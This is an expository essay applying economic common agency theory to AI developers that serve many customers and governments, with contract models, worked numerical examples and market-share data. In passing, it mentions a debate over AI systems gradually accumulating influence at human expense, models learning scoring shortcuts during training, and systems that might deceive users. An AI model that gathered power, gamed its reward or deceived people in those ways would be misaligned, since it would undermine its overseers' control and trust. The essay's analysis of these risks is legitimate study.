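# Common agency theory and AI systems that serve many principals

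## What common agency is and how it describes a widely used AI model

In common agency, several parties independently try to influence one agent whose choices affect them all. Economists have studied it since the 1980s, usually in the context of brokers, taxpayers and regulated firms, and large AI models are a new case. In one day, the same model may summarise loan files for a bank, write code for the bank's closest rival, draft replies to citizens' letters for a ministry and explain a chemistry problem to a student. The bank judges the model by how many summaries its staff have to correct, the rival by whether the code passes its tests, the ministry by how many replies draw a complaint, and the student by whether the explanation makes sense. A single developer made one set of choices about training data, speed, caution and cost for all four, though each would have preferred a somewhat different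 set.

### Principals, agents and outsiders

A *principal* is a party that rewards or directs someone else to get results it wants, and the *agent* is the party that chooses the action. In the case above, the bank, its rival, the ministry and the student are principals, and the developer is the agent. An *attribute* is one dimension of what the agent produces, such as speed, accuracy, privacy or safety for third parties. Principals can seldom see attributes directly, so each bases its reward on a *performance measure*, a quantity it can observe, such as the bank's count of corrected summaries. An *outsider* is someone who is affected by the agent's action but neither rewards nor directs the agent, such as a loan applicant whose income the model misread.

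The measure a system learns from can differ greatly from the attribute a principal cares about. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of software that predicts where crime will occur. The buyer wants less crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which reflect police activity more closely than they reflect crime. Districts that the police once patrolled heavily show more arrests, so the software marks them as high-risk, and more patrols follow. The residents bear the result and have the least power to correct it. LaCroix counts everyone a system affects as a principal of some kind. Economists use the term more narrowly, which has an advantage in such cases because it makes clear that the residents have no reward to offer or withhold.

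### From one principal to several

The simplest case in the theory is *exclusive agency*, in which one agent serves one principal. For example, an owner hires a manager, cannot watch everything the manager does, and so ties the manager's pay to profit. This is hard because the owner knows less than the manager. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) describes how employers lack information both before and after hiring. A job candidate knows more about their own abilities than the employer does, which causes a problem economists call adverse selection. After hiring, the employer may struggle to tell whether the employee did the work well (moral hazard).

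When there are several principals, they may also conflict with one another. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) sets out the general model. The principals simultaneously announce what each will pay for every possible outcome, without consulting one another. The agent sees the offers, then chooses an action or declines to take part. The principals observe the outcome but not the action, and the agent cares only about the total payment on offer.

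An invented example illustrates that last assumption. Suppose a developer can build its next model for speed or for accuracy, and accuracy costs 1 more. A bank offers 6 for a fast model and 1 for an accurate one, while a ministry offers 2 for a fast model and 9 for an accurate one. The offers total 8 for speed and 10 for accuracy, so the developer chooses accuracy, which earns it 1 more after the extra cost. The bank can reverse this by adding more than 1 to its offer for speed, because the developer does not care who pays. The ministry can then raise its own offer. An equilibrium is a set of offers that no principal gains by changing while the others keep theirs fixed. Each principal in effect undoes the others' offers before making its own, and Bernheim and Whinston proved that where hidden action already causes losses, this generally adds to them.

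In common agency, the principals make their offers separately. The shareholders of a company disagree about many things, but they set the managers' pay through a collective procedure, so Bernheim and Whinston treat them as one principal. In other cases cooperation is unlikely, as between state and federal agencies, or illegal, as between competitors in the same industry. The bank and its rival could not simply agree on what to reward in a shared supplier.

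### Delegated and intrinsic common agency

Bernheim and Whinston distinguish two ways an agent can come to have several principals. In *delegated* common agency, the principals choose, perhaps independently, to give certain decisions to the same agent. Their main example was wholesale trade, where agents and brokers often sold for several manufacturers at once. In the 1972 US census of wholesale trade, agents and brokers handled over $85 billion of $695 billion in sales. Even manufacturers whose products did not compete could each want more of the same broker's selling time.

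Common agency is *intrinsic* when the agent holds the right to make the decision from the start and several authorities have power over the agent. For example, a US firm owes income tax to both the federal government and a state, and the two governments may want different balances between equity and efficiency. In some companies, a brand manager answers to the heads of marketing and finance, who both have a say in the manager's pay.

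An AI developer is in both positions. Its customers chose it and can leave, which is delegated agency, but the governments of the places where it operates did not need its consent to become its principals. The 1986 model fits the governments better, because it assumes that any one principal can make the agent drop out. A regulator can come close to that within its own territory, whereas a bank that takes its business elsewhere can't stop the developer from serving everyone else. Bernheim and Whinston remark that their results still hold when restated without this assumption, but a regulator's greater leverage matters for who gets what from a shared model.

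### Three different agents

In discussions of AI, "the agent" can mean the company, the model during training, or the model in use. Payment and hidden action take a different form in each case.

The theory applies almost literally to the developer, which chooses how to build the model and receives revenue as payment. Few customers write out a schedule of rewards like the one in the numerical example. Most pay a list price per token (the fragment of text by which developers bill) or a subscription, and they reward the developer by buying more or less. The strength of the incentive is therefore how much their spending changes when an attribute of the model improves. Customers cannot see the work behind the product, such as which data the developer used, which tests it skipped and how hard it looked for rare failures. Revenue can also reward the developer for acting against customers' interests.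 In May, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, had called Anthropic's incentives "misaligned". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, one of Kharazian's reasons for doubt about the company is that it earns more when customers run expensive models, whether or not a cheaper one would do.

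During much of training, a program scores an AI model's outputs and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score, or reward signal, serves as payment, although the model gets nothing it could keep or spend. LaCroix points out that a human agent already has its own interests, while an AI system's objectives come from its programming, and problems arise because nobody can specify an objective completely. How the model reached its score is hidden. It may have learned the task, or a shortcut that stops working on unfamiliar data.

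Training is common agency only if separate groups each set their own reward and nobody decides on the total. If a developer combines the views of paid raters, customers and its own safety staff into a single score, the case resembles that of the shareholders, who act as one principal despite disagreeing among themselves.

A deployed model takes instructions from its developer, from the *deployer* (the firm or public body that builds a service on it) and from the user. These principals give the model instructions instead of offering it payment. The instructions affect the model's behaviour only because training has made it respond to them, and to any rules the developer has set for ranking them. How the model carries out a task is hidden from the principals. Kolt observes that a buyer may not know beforehand whether a general assistant can handle a specialised business task, and may not be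 able to tell afterwards whether it did so effectively and ethically. An agent that works at superhuman speed and scale is also hard to monitor.

The company and the model are separate agents that are easy to confuse. Customers pay for accuracy, which gives the company a reason to want it. The company must then find a training score that captures accuracy, and the model must learn accuracy from that score and carry it over to a ministry's letters. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. A bank that withdraws its business changes the developer's reasons for building the next model, but doesn't change the model the bank was using.

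LaCroix proposes that alignment gets harder as a model becomes more general, is deployed more widely and affects a more diverse group of people. LaCroix contrasts general language models with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which had one well-specified target and few direct stakeholders. LaCroix offers the proposal as a structural claim, not a theorem, and the comparison is only suggestive, since protein folding differs from office work in many ways besides the number of principals.

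### How few developers serve how many principals

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 88% of organisations surveyed in 2025 used AI, and 70% used generative AI in at least one business function. A very small number of developers supply these organisations.

According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on company spending published in November, Anthropic took 55% of what enterprises spent on calling models from their own software, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Together the three developers took 95%, up from 88% a year earlier. Menlo, a venture capital firm, is an investor in Anthropic, so the ranking calls for some care. Spending also overstates how concentrated use is, because open-source models, which firms can run without paying the original developer, had 4% of spending but 19% of usage.

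Ramp's data come from the card payments and invoices of the businesses that use its services. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of those businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, 6.3% paid SpaceXAI and 56.8% paid at least one AI provider. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares together exceed the 56.8% by 28.6 percentage points, so at least 28.6% of the businesses, or at least half of those that paid any provider, paid both. The textbook model of many principals sharing one agent should therefore be amended to one in which many principals share a few agents and many of those principals use two.

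These counts have gaps. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that the Ramp index misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and how intensively a firm uses what it buys. Ramp's customers are also mostly American. The order of the developers also changes with the question asked. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on an August survey that asked enterprises for their main platform for building AI agents. Of the 162 that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. It is uncertain which developer leads, but the same three keep taking most of the market. No comparable public count seems to exist for governments, so the share of ministries that rely on these developers can only be guessed.

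Spending is also concentrated among a few principals. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in the Ramp data, and that these are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. An agent that responds to the total of its principals' offers responds mostly to the large ones, so the student in the opening case is a principal but has very little influence.

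### Doubts about applying the theory to AI

Economists developed agency theory for people and firms, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to AI. This question became central to an argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems slowly accumulate influence at human expense. Hanson replied that this would require enormous *agency rents* (what an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to secure its work), and that the economic literature gives no reason to expect them. In a February 2020 forum essay, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Tom Davidson and a co-author reviewed that literature and concluded that it provides little evidence for either side.

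Their most serious doubt concerns capability. Economists almost never model a principal who is less able than the agent. After an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, the pair found only two papers that do. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told them that such models are possible and that economists have simply been asking other questions. This partly answers the doubt, but a harder problem is that nearly all the models also assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. Daniel Garrett, another microeconomist, discussed with them a principal who rewards lower carbon dioxide emissions without realising that one way to get them would kill everyone. Such a model is easy to write, but we learn little from it because it assumes its conclusion, and Garrett warned against reading the literature as proof that such incentives cannot arise. The gap is more familiar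 when the developer is the agent, since a bank knows less about training models than its supplier does, much as it knows less about building lifts than the company that supplies them.

Davidson and his co-author also call the models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can overturn the results. They quote a standard textbook, which concedes that very few general results exist about the best form of contract. This criticism seems right. A theorem about common agency yields a prediction only where its conditions hold, so one has to check, for each channel of influence, what the principals observe and whether the agent can turn any of them down. Davidson and his co-author thought that new models designed for AI could be informative, above all about the size of agency rents.

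Stuart Armstrong, another participant in the debate, objected that the theory assumes working courts and that institutions might not be able to enforce contracts involving advanced AI. Davidson and his co-author answered that enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as capable as humans, or where powerful AI systems help to enforce contracts, and that people would otherwise stop using them. A commenter doubted the last claim, since people might keep using a system if the losses seemed small compared with the gains, or if it deceived them. Another commenter proposed reading the "contract" as the motivation that designers build into an AI system, which needs no court. This depends on designers being able to instil the motivation they intend, and the same commenter granted that the program may be too complicated for humans to understand. Developers, by contrast, sign ordinary contracts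 under ordinary law, but a court can enforce a promise about privacy only if someone can show what happened to the data.

AI systems also earn no wages. The essay proposes substituting another resource, such as computing power, for money. Kolt is more sceptical, because pay for performance relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and giving it to them might create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that problems with AI agents often stem from their competence rather than their motivation. A customer-service system, for example, may misstate a company's policy in an unfamiliar case without any motive for doing so. If the deployed model is the agent, this is a strong objection to any result that depends on the agent weighing rewards against effort. The objection is much weaker if the developer is the agent, because the developer does weigh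 them, and its decisions about where to direct its effort determine much of the model's competence.

Even where the theory fits, agency rents are too narrow a measure of what can go wrong, because they count only what the principal loses to the agent. Davidson and his co-author note that an AI accident could harm all of humanity. Smaller harms can also fall on outsiders. A bank and a developer may both accept the rate at which a model misreads loan applications, but agency rents would leave out the applicants' losses.

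## Why several principals get weaker effort than one

Principals who set their rewards separately usually get less effort from an agent than a single principal would, even if they all want the agent to work hard. Bernheim and Whinston explained why in a 1986 paper. Avinash Dixit later built a simpler version of their model that shows how large the loss of effort can be.

### How each principal undoes the others' offers

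The 1986 model has J *risk-neutral* principals, meaning that they care about their average gain and not how much it varies. They cannot see the agent's action, so they pay for outcomes. The action determines only how likely each outcome is. If the agent is an AI developer, the action might be how thoroughly it tests a model before release, and the outcome might be whether the model causes zero, a few, or many serious failures in its first year.

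Let π be the probabilities of the outcomes under a given action, q what each outcome is worth to all the principals together, and y the total payment they promise for each outcome. The action's expected worth is π·q, the sum of each outcome's worth times its probability. Principals acting as one would choose payments to maximize π·(q − y), given how the agent responds.

A principal acting alone values the outcomes at qᵢ and pays yᵢ, so it keeps qᵢ − yᵢ. The agent responds only to the total, however, and any principal can change the total. It first cancels the others' offers by charging the agent whatever they promise to pay, and then adds the total offer it would like the agent to face. Its own payment is therefore the new total minus the others' payments, and it keeps

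qᵢ + (the others' payments) − y

It is as if the principal received the others' payments as income and then paid the agent's entire reward itself.

In equilibrium, all J principals have to be satisfied with the same total, y₀. Bernheim and Whinston added up the J objectives and found that the equilibrium action and payments must maximise

π·(q + (J − 1)y₀ − Jy)

They also proved the converse, that any action and payments that maximise this expression can arise in equilibrium, provided the principals together do at least as well as they would without the agent.

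Dividing the expression by J shows the source of the problem. Each principal weighs only 1/J of the joint gain q but all of the agent's reward y. Bernheim and Whinston compare this to hidden side payments, in which every principal gives 1/J of its gain to each of the others through the agent. After those transfers, all the principals want the same thing, so none of them gains by changing its offer. Almost any division of the net gain among them is possible, because fixed fees can move money between principals without affecting what the agent does.

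### What the principals lose, and when

In equilibrium, separate principals together pay the agent the least that would get it to take the action it takes (Theorem 1 in the paper). A principal that has offset the others' offers is choosing the total payment itself, and any excess would reduce its own gain. The loss from having several principals therefore comes from which action the agent takes.

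Bernheim and Whinston showed that when cooperating principals would lose nothing to hidden effort, separate principals can do equally well. Their Theorem 2 covers three such cases. The agent may already prefer the action that suits the principals best, so that a flat fee is enough. It may not care which action it takes. Or it may be risk-neutral, in which case the principals can let it keep the full gain from its work in return for a fixed sum, which gives it every reason to choose well.

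Theorem 3 covers a less favorable case, an agent who dislikes risk and responds smoothly to small changes in pay. If the best joint scheme has to pay this agent different amounts for different outcomes, separate principals cannot reach the joint optimum in any equilibrium. An agent with only a few possible actions does not respond smoothly, so it may still choose the best action if that action is far better for the principals than the rest. For example, a developer that can either run a standard security review or skip it might run the review however many customers it has, but small changes in reward would shift the number of extra days it spends looking for rare faults.

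Theorem 4 shows that, under certain conditions, the agent works too little, in the sense that the principals would gain together from slightly more effort. The agent chooses a single level of effort and, for the same pay, prefers less. Bernheim and Whinston assume that to get a little more effort, the principals must add most to the payments that are already highest, which makes the pay schedule steeper. An agent who dislikes risk will accept a steeper schedule only if average pay rises too. With one further condition on how the joint gain changes with effort, the agent's effort is also below the joint optimum.

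Suppose five principals could get more effort from an agent by offering a steeper pay schedule. At the existing rates of pay, the extra effort would be worth 100 to them together, but the steeper schedule would raise average pay by 40. Acting as one, they would make the change and gain 60. Acting alone, each principal compares its own share of the benefit, 20, with the full 40, and leaves its offer as it is. This is *free-riding*, or paying too little for something because others are expected to pay. The cause is unusual, since effort is too low because every principal treats the agent's whole reward as its own expense at the margin, not because anyone is hiding a preference or refusing to pay a bill.

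Bernheim and Whinston could not prove that their model always has an equilibrium. They proved that one exists when the agent has two actions and in one other special case, and they found no counterexample. They also sketched institutional remedies, including a risk-neutral intermediary between the principals and the agent.

### Dixit's linear model

Theorem 4 does not give the size of the loss, but a short calculation does in Dixit's version, where every principal pays a fixed fee plus a constant bonus for each unit of a measured result. The university lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) set out the calculation for two principals and two results.

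A bank wants accurate summaries and a ministry wants good letters, both from the same developer. Each unit of effort on a task raises that task's result by one unit, and luck adds a random amount with mean zero and variance v. Effort of x on a task costs the developer kx²/2. The developer dislikes risk and counts each unit of variance in its pay as a loss of α/2. The tasks do not interfere with each other, so the bank's result can be treated separately. Each unit of that result is worth p to the bank. The result's *incentive power*, s, is the sum of the two principals' bonus rates on it.

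The developer earns sx from the bonus and bears the cost kx²/2, so it chooses effort of s/k. If the bank and the ministry act as one, they must set a fixed fee that makes up for the developer's effort and risk, and so in effect they pay for both. They choose s to maximise

ps/k − s²/(2k) − αvs²/2

The best choice is s = p/(1 + αvk). This incentive is weaker than the full value p because a stronger one would put too much risk on the developer. The larger αvk is, the more serious this problem and the weaker the incentive.

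Now let them act separately, with the bank offering a bonus rate of *a* on its own result and the ministry offering *b* on the same result. By the undoing argument, the bank behaves like a sole principal for whom the result is worth p + b, its own value plus what the ministry pays. It therefore wants a total s for which s(1 + αvk) = p + b. The ministry doesn't care about the bank's result, but after undoing the bank's offer it behaves as if the result were worth *a*, and wants s(1 + αvk) = *a*. The two rates add up to s, so adding the equations gives 2s(1 + αvk) = p + s, or s = p/(1 + 2αvk). With n principals, the same steps lead to

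s = p/(1 + nαvk)

The table shows this for a result worth 1 per unit (p = 1), with k = 1 and αvk = 1. The last column is the average value of the result minus the costs of effort and risk.

| Number of principals | Bonus rate from the one who wants the result | Bonus rate from each of the others | Total incentive power | Joint net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | none | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
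| 10 | 10/11 | −1/11 | 1/11 | 0.08 |

Adding a second principal reduces effort by a third but reduces the net gain by only about a ninth, because the developer also works less and bears less risk. With ten principals, the net gain is two thirds lower than with one.

The ministry has nothing against accurate loan summaries, yet it sets a negative rate on them, paying the developer less when they improve. Its offer works like insurance. The bank's bonus exposes the developer to luck, and the ministry in effect takes a third of a unit when the bank's result is one unit better than expected and pays a third of a unit when it is one unit worse. This lowers both the developer's risk and the effort it chooses to make, so the ministry can offer the deal on terms that leave itself better off. The bank loses out because the developer now has less reason to work on summaries. It raises its own rate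 from 1/2 to 2/3, which only partly makes up for the penalty, and likewise sets a negative rate on the ministry's letters. According to *Incentives for Effort*, the penalties get worse if the tasks are *substitutes*, meaning that more effort on one makes effort on the other harder.

The developer responds to the sum of all the contracts. An observer who saw only the bank's contract would wrongly think that the developer had a strong incentive, since 2/3 is more than a single joint principal would offer.

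The dilution is just as large when the principals have no conflict. Suppose the bank and the ministry want the same result and each values it at 1/2. Neither has reason to penalise it, and each offers a bonus rate of 1/6, so the total is again 1/3.

Principals who agree can free-ride on checking the agent as well as on paying it. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, modelled two legislative committees that both want an agency to carry out a project. Either can pay for an audit of the agency's costs, and both learn what it finds. If an audit costs 3 and is worth 2 to each committee, they would gain from it together, but neither will order it alone. Gailmard found that better auditing methods can make things worse, since a more informative audit by one committee gives the other more reason to wait. For some values in the model, the committees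 do audit as much as they should. An investigation may also bring a committee publicity that it does not have to share.

### When the dilution disappears

In Dixit's model, the dilution depends on each principal being able to see and reward the other's result. If the ministry cannot attach a penalty to the bank's summaries, b is zero and the bank sets s = p/(1 + αvk), as a joint principal would. Banning penalties works here because only the bank wants the result. In the example where both principals want it, each makes a positive offer anyway, so the ban changes nothing. *Incentives for Effort* adds that it is hard in practice to keep principals from learning about each other's results, especially in politics.

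The dilution also disappears if the agent is risk-neutral. With α equal to zero, the formula gives s = p for any number of principals. But this result holds only if the agent can bear losses. An agent that receives the full value of its work as a bonus must pay the principals a fixed sum in return (a negative fixed fee), so it may lose money in a bad year. Many agents cannot bear such losses, or the law protects them from having to. Economists call this protection *limited liability*.

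With limited liability, even a risk-neutral agent gets weak incentives from several principals. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, analysed the case where the agent's total pay can never fall below zero and the principals pay in proportion to results. If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, as in Dixit's model, the combined incentive from n principals is 1/(n + 1) of the value of the result. That is 1/2 for one principal, 1/3 for two and 1/11 for ten. The separate offers from two principals are again +2/3 and −1/3. These are the same numbers as in the table, although this agent is risk-neutral. Incentives are weak here because the principals cannot charge the agent a fee to recover a generous bonus.

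### Why linear contracts are less artificial than they look

Dixit considered only linear contracts, which have a constant bonus rate, apparently to simplify the algebra. Bernheim and Whinston let principals promise any payment for any outcome. More recent work gives a reason to take linear contracts seriously, because principals who know little about the agent may do best with simple contracts.

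Marku, Ocampo and Tondji (2022), in *Robust Contracts in Common Agency*, studied two investors whose projects share a manager. The investors know only some of the actions the manager could take, and each judges a contract by the least it could earn, whatever the unknown actions turn out to be. Marku and colleagues proved that whatever one investor offers, the other has a best reply of a particular linear form, which ties its own gain to the manager's total pay. When both investors use such contracts, they and the manager each receive a fixed share of the combined output, so an unforeseen action that earns the manager more also earns the investors more. This result bears on a doubt about applying agency theory to AI, which is that the usual models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent.

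Zuo reaches a similar answer by assuming a different kind of ignorance, in which principals know only the average result of each level of effort, not how results vary around it. A bonus for passing a threshold is risky for them because its cost and effect depend on how often the agent passes by luck. The cost and effect of a linear contract depend only on the average. Zuo proved that for any set of contracts in common agency, there is a set of linear contracts, with fixed fees allowed, that gives every principal at least as good a worst case.

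"Robust" in these results refers to what a principal can be sure of getting, so a robust contract can still give the agent weak incentives. In the model of Marku and colleagues, the manager's share of output is lower when the investors compete than when they collude, because each investor ignores how taking a larger share affects the other. Total output net of costs is also lower, or at best the same. By their formulas, if the best action that both investors know of costs a quarter of the output it produces, colluding investors leave the manager half of the output, while competing investors leave about 42%.

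The comparison depends on whether investors can take money from the manager. The figures above assume only that the manager's total pay cannot be negative, so one investor can take back some of what the other pays. Marku and colleagues also considered a stricter rule under which no investor may take money from the manager. An investor who wants a share of the other project's output must then pay a fixed fee for it, which makes free-riding expensive, and the manager ends up with a larger share than under collusion. Without any limited liability, the outcome is fully efficient because the investors sell their claims to the manager, who then bears all the risk. The usual prediction of weaker incentives can therefore reverse depending on the liability rule, even if the number of principals stays the same.

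### Evidence from bodies with several overseers

The best field test comes from India, where the boundaries of administrative districts and electoral constituencies overlap haphazardly. A senior official in each rural block, a unit of local administration, plays a large part in running the National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, the largest employment programme in the world. Some blocks lie within one state legislator's constituency, while others span two or more, so their officials answer to several politicians. Gulzar and Pasquale (2016), in *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development*, matched records for 465,214 villages in 5,460 blocks, of which 2,076 were split between politicians.

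Gulzar and Pasquale compared villages within the same constituency, then only those within 25 kilometres of a border between a split and an unsplit block. Such villages should be much alike apart from the number of politicians overseeing the official, and census measures of schools, roads, population and other features were mostly similar. Days worked and the number of people employed were roughly 7 to 12% lower in split blocks, depending on the method. They also checked whether politicians might have redrawn constituencies to suit themselves. The gap was larger where the boundaries had not changed, which is the opposite of what manipulation would produce.

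The result is less robust in absolute numbers than in percentages. Across all villages, split blocks had only 170 fewer workdays per village cluster, out of an average of about 12,800, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Near the borders, the gap was statistically significant, at 837 days out of about 13,050, or 6%. Percentage measures give more weight to places where the programme barely operates, so some of the effect may come from them.

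It is also hard to tell whether free-riding or confusion explains the poorer results. A second politician adds some supervision but gives the first a reason to do less, and two politicians may give an official contradictory instructions. One finding favours the free-riding explanation. In a summary of the study, Gulzar and Pasquale report that the gap shrinks where politicians can claim credit for improvements, which should make them less inclined to leave the work to a colleague.

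Overlapping boundaries of the same kind have also produced evidence that having more politicians can help. In *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth*, Dutta, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) compared areas governed by several politicians with neighbouring areas governed by one. The areas with several politicians had more new firms, lower unemployment and more economic activity. This finding is compatible with the earlier one if the politicians wanted different things in the two cases. Having several overseers weakens an official's incentive to do what they want, which is harmful if they want a jobs programme to run well but may be helpful if they want favours from local businesses.

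Studies of refuse collection are similarly divided. Sørensen, in *Does Public Ownership Impair Efficiency in Norwegian Refuse Collection?*, found that companies owned jointly by several Norwegian municipalities were less cost-efficient, and that the cost of dispersed ownership often outweighed the savings from operating at a larger scale. Dijkgraaf and Gradus (2011), in *Efficiency effects of privatising refuse collection*, studied almost all Dutch municipalities from 1998 to 2010. They found that cooperation between municipalities reduced costs and, after controlling for lasting differences between places, reduced them more than private contracts did. These cases test the theory less directly than the Indian one because municipalities that own a company together may decide its managers' pay through a single board, and would then count as one principal.

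### Which case fits an AI developer

The whole argument concerns the developer, since a model in training has no income at risk and needs no compensation for bearing it.

A developer's customers cannot easily penalise it for the results it produces for each other. A bank can see how well a model summarises its own loan files, but it cannot see how many complaints the ministry's letters draw, or charge the developer for reducing them. Without such penalties, the dilution disappears for a result that only one customer wants. Dixit's model therefore gives no reason to expect a developer to neglect a bank's summaries just because it has thousands of other customers, so long as work for them does not make work for the bank more costly.

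But customers also want many of the same things, such as a model that seldom invents facts, and may judge these by the same published tests. If no customer can penalise, n in Dixit's formula counts only the customers who still offer something. Suppose such an attribute is worth 1 in total and αvk is again 1. If ten customers value it equally, each offers a bonus rate of about 0.009, for a total of 1/11, compared with the 1/2 they would have set together. If instead one of the ten accounts for 0.9 of the value, that customer offers 0.45 and the others offer nothing. The incentive is then almost as strong as the joint one, because the large customer has nobody to rely on. Spending is concentrated among a small share of businesses, which should therefore limit the dilution. It won't remove it, since that share still includes many firms that could rely on one another to offer the incentive.

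The developer's attitude to risk is harder to judge. Investors who hold shares in many companies may not mind much if one developer's revenue swings, which would bring α close to zero. However, a developer does not pay its customers in advance for the right to keep everything they gain from a better model, which is the arrangement that makes a risk-neutral agent efficient. Customers also cannot pay a negative price. This partly resembles the stricter rule under which Marku and colleagues found that competition strengthens incentives, but each investor in their model makes payments that depend on both projects. We therefore cannot tell from the theory whether having several customers weakens or strengthens the developer's incentives without knowing which results the customers share and what each can observe.

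Governments come closer to meeting the conditions for dilution, because several of them can see the same public failures of a model and fine its developer. Penalties of Dixit's kind are probably still rare, because a regulator normally fines a company over harm that it cares about, whereas the ministry in the example penalises a result it is indifferent to. Free-riding on oversight, as in Gailmard's model, seems the more likely problem, and it can arise among customers too. A regulator or bank that pays for a thorough search for rare faults in a widely used model and publishes the results bears the whole cost, while everyone else who depends on the model can read them for free.

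## Which attributes are underpaid and which no one pays for

A developer's total reward affects how hard it works, and the attributes it is rewarded for affect what it works on. The bank from the opening example, like nearly every other customer, wants an AI model that seldom invents facts. The bank also wants the model to flag any loan file unlike those the model has handled before, but the bank's staff can't check thousands of files to see whether it does. Loan applicants want the model to handle their records carefully even where the bank would never notice a lapse. The developer has too little reason to supply any of these attributes, but the causes differ and need different remedies.

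The care that applicants want is an *unrewarded attribute*, meaning that someone values it but no principal's reward depends on it. Flagging odd files is also unrewarded as long as the bank cannot observe it. Reliability earns the developer something, but less than it is worth.

### Attributes that many principals value a little

Suppose ten customers would each gain 1 from a more reliable model, and the improvement costs the developer 6. If the customers can only contribute voluntarily, each may wait for the others to pay, and the developer may never make the improvement.

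This free-riding disappears if the customers know the developer's costs, can see what it does and can promise a full schedule of payments. Each can then make a truthful offer, in which the payment rises with reliability by what the increase is worth to that customer. The ten offers together add 10 to the developer's revenue for an improvement that costs 6, so the developer makes the improvement. A customer who wants to pay less can lower its whole schedule by a fixed amount, which leaves the reward for improving unchanged.

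*Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2025) shows that the problem returns when the developer knows its costs but the principals do not. The principals must offer enough to persuade a high-cost developer, so they overpay a low-cost one, which can earn a profit. Each principal offers less for extra output to recover some of that profit, and ignores how the lower output harms the other principals. Martimort and Stole compare this to over-harvesting a common resource.

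One of Martimort and Stole's examples has two identical principals who each value a unit of output at s. The agent's cost of producing q units is θq + q²/2, and the principals know only that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium that Martimort and Stole focus on, output is 2s − 3θ. By their formulas, a single principal with both stakes would get 2s − 2θ, and principals who knew θ would get 2s − θ. With s = 2 and θ = 0.5, output is 3.5 if the principals know θ, 3 with one uninformed principal and 2.5 with two. If four uninformed principals shared the same total stake, it would be 1.5. Martimort and Stole also prove that as the number of principals grows and the total stake stays fixed, their influence on the agent approaches zero, because no single principal gains enough from influencing the agent to justify the payment. When stakes are unequal, a principal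 with a small one may stop paying a high-cost agent and leave the larger principals to pay.

Most AI customers pay a posted price instead of offering a schedule. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence explained why a monopolist that sets both price and quality can choose the wrong level of quality. The seller gains from better quality only if it can charge more or sell more, and both depend on the marginal buyer, who is close to not buying. The seller can't tell from prices how much its more committed customers value quality.

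For example, a developer might sell one AI model at one price to a hospital, a school and a hobbyist, who would pay at most 200, 120 and 100. Its most profitable price is 100, at which all three buy. A more reliable version would be worth 30 more to the hospital, 10 more to the school and 2 more to the hobbyist. The developer can raise the price by only 2 without losing the hobbyist, so it earns 6 more from an improvement that its customers value at 42. If the improvement costs 12, the developer won't make it. But if the hobbyist cared more than the others about a chatty tone, the developer would make the model too chatty.

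Three features of the AI market weaken this result. Developers have rivals, so the customers who matter at the margin probably include those about to switch, and some of these are large. A developer can also sell several versions at different prices. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen) analyzes this case, with every buyer choosing from the same list of prices and qualities. The hospital can then pay for a better version, although Sibly (2008) notes that in the standard analysis quality is still inefficiently low in every version except the best. And a customer who pays by the token is at the margin for some of its use even if it would never leave. Sibly (2007) points out that most of the literature rules this out by assuming each customer buys a single unit. But a hospital that buys a few more tokens because reliability has improved probably uses them for its least important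 work, so the developer still learns little about what reliability is worth in a diagnosis.

### Attributes that principals value but cannot measure

A bonus affects both how hard an agent works and what it works on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, built a theory on this observation, starting from a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to pupils to improve a performance rating.

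In their model, the agent divides effort between a task the principal can measure and one it cannot. Let B₁ and B₂ be what an extra unit of effort on each is worth to the principal. The marginal cost of each task rises by k for every unit of effort on that task and by c for every unit on the other, so the tasks are substitutes when c is positive. With α and v again standing for the agent's dislike of risk and the variance of the measure, the best bonus rate on the measured task is

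s = (B₁ − B₂c/k) / (1 + αv(k − c²/k))

The second term in the numerator is the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaces. With k = 1, c = 0.5, αv = 1 and B₁ = 1, the best rate is 0.57 if only the measured task matters, 0.29 if the two tasks are equally valuable, and zero if the unmeasured task is worth twice as much. If the unmeasured task is worth more than that, the principal would do best to penalise good measured results.

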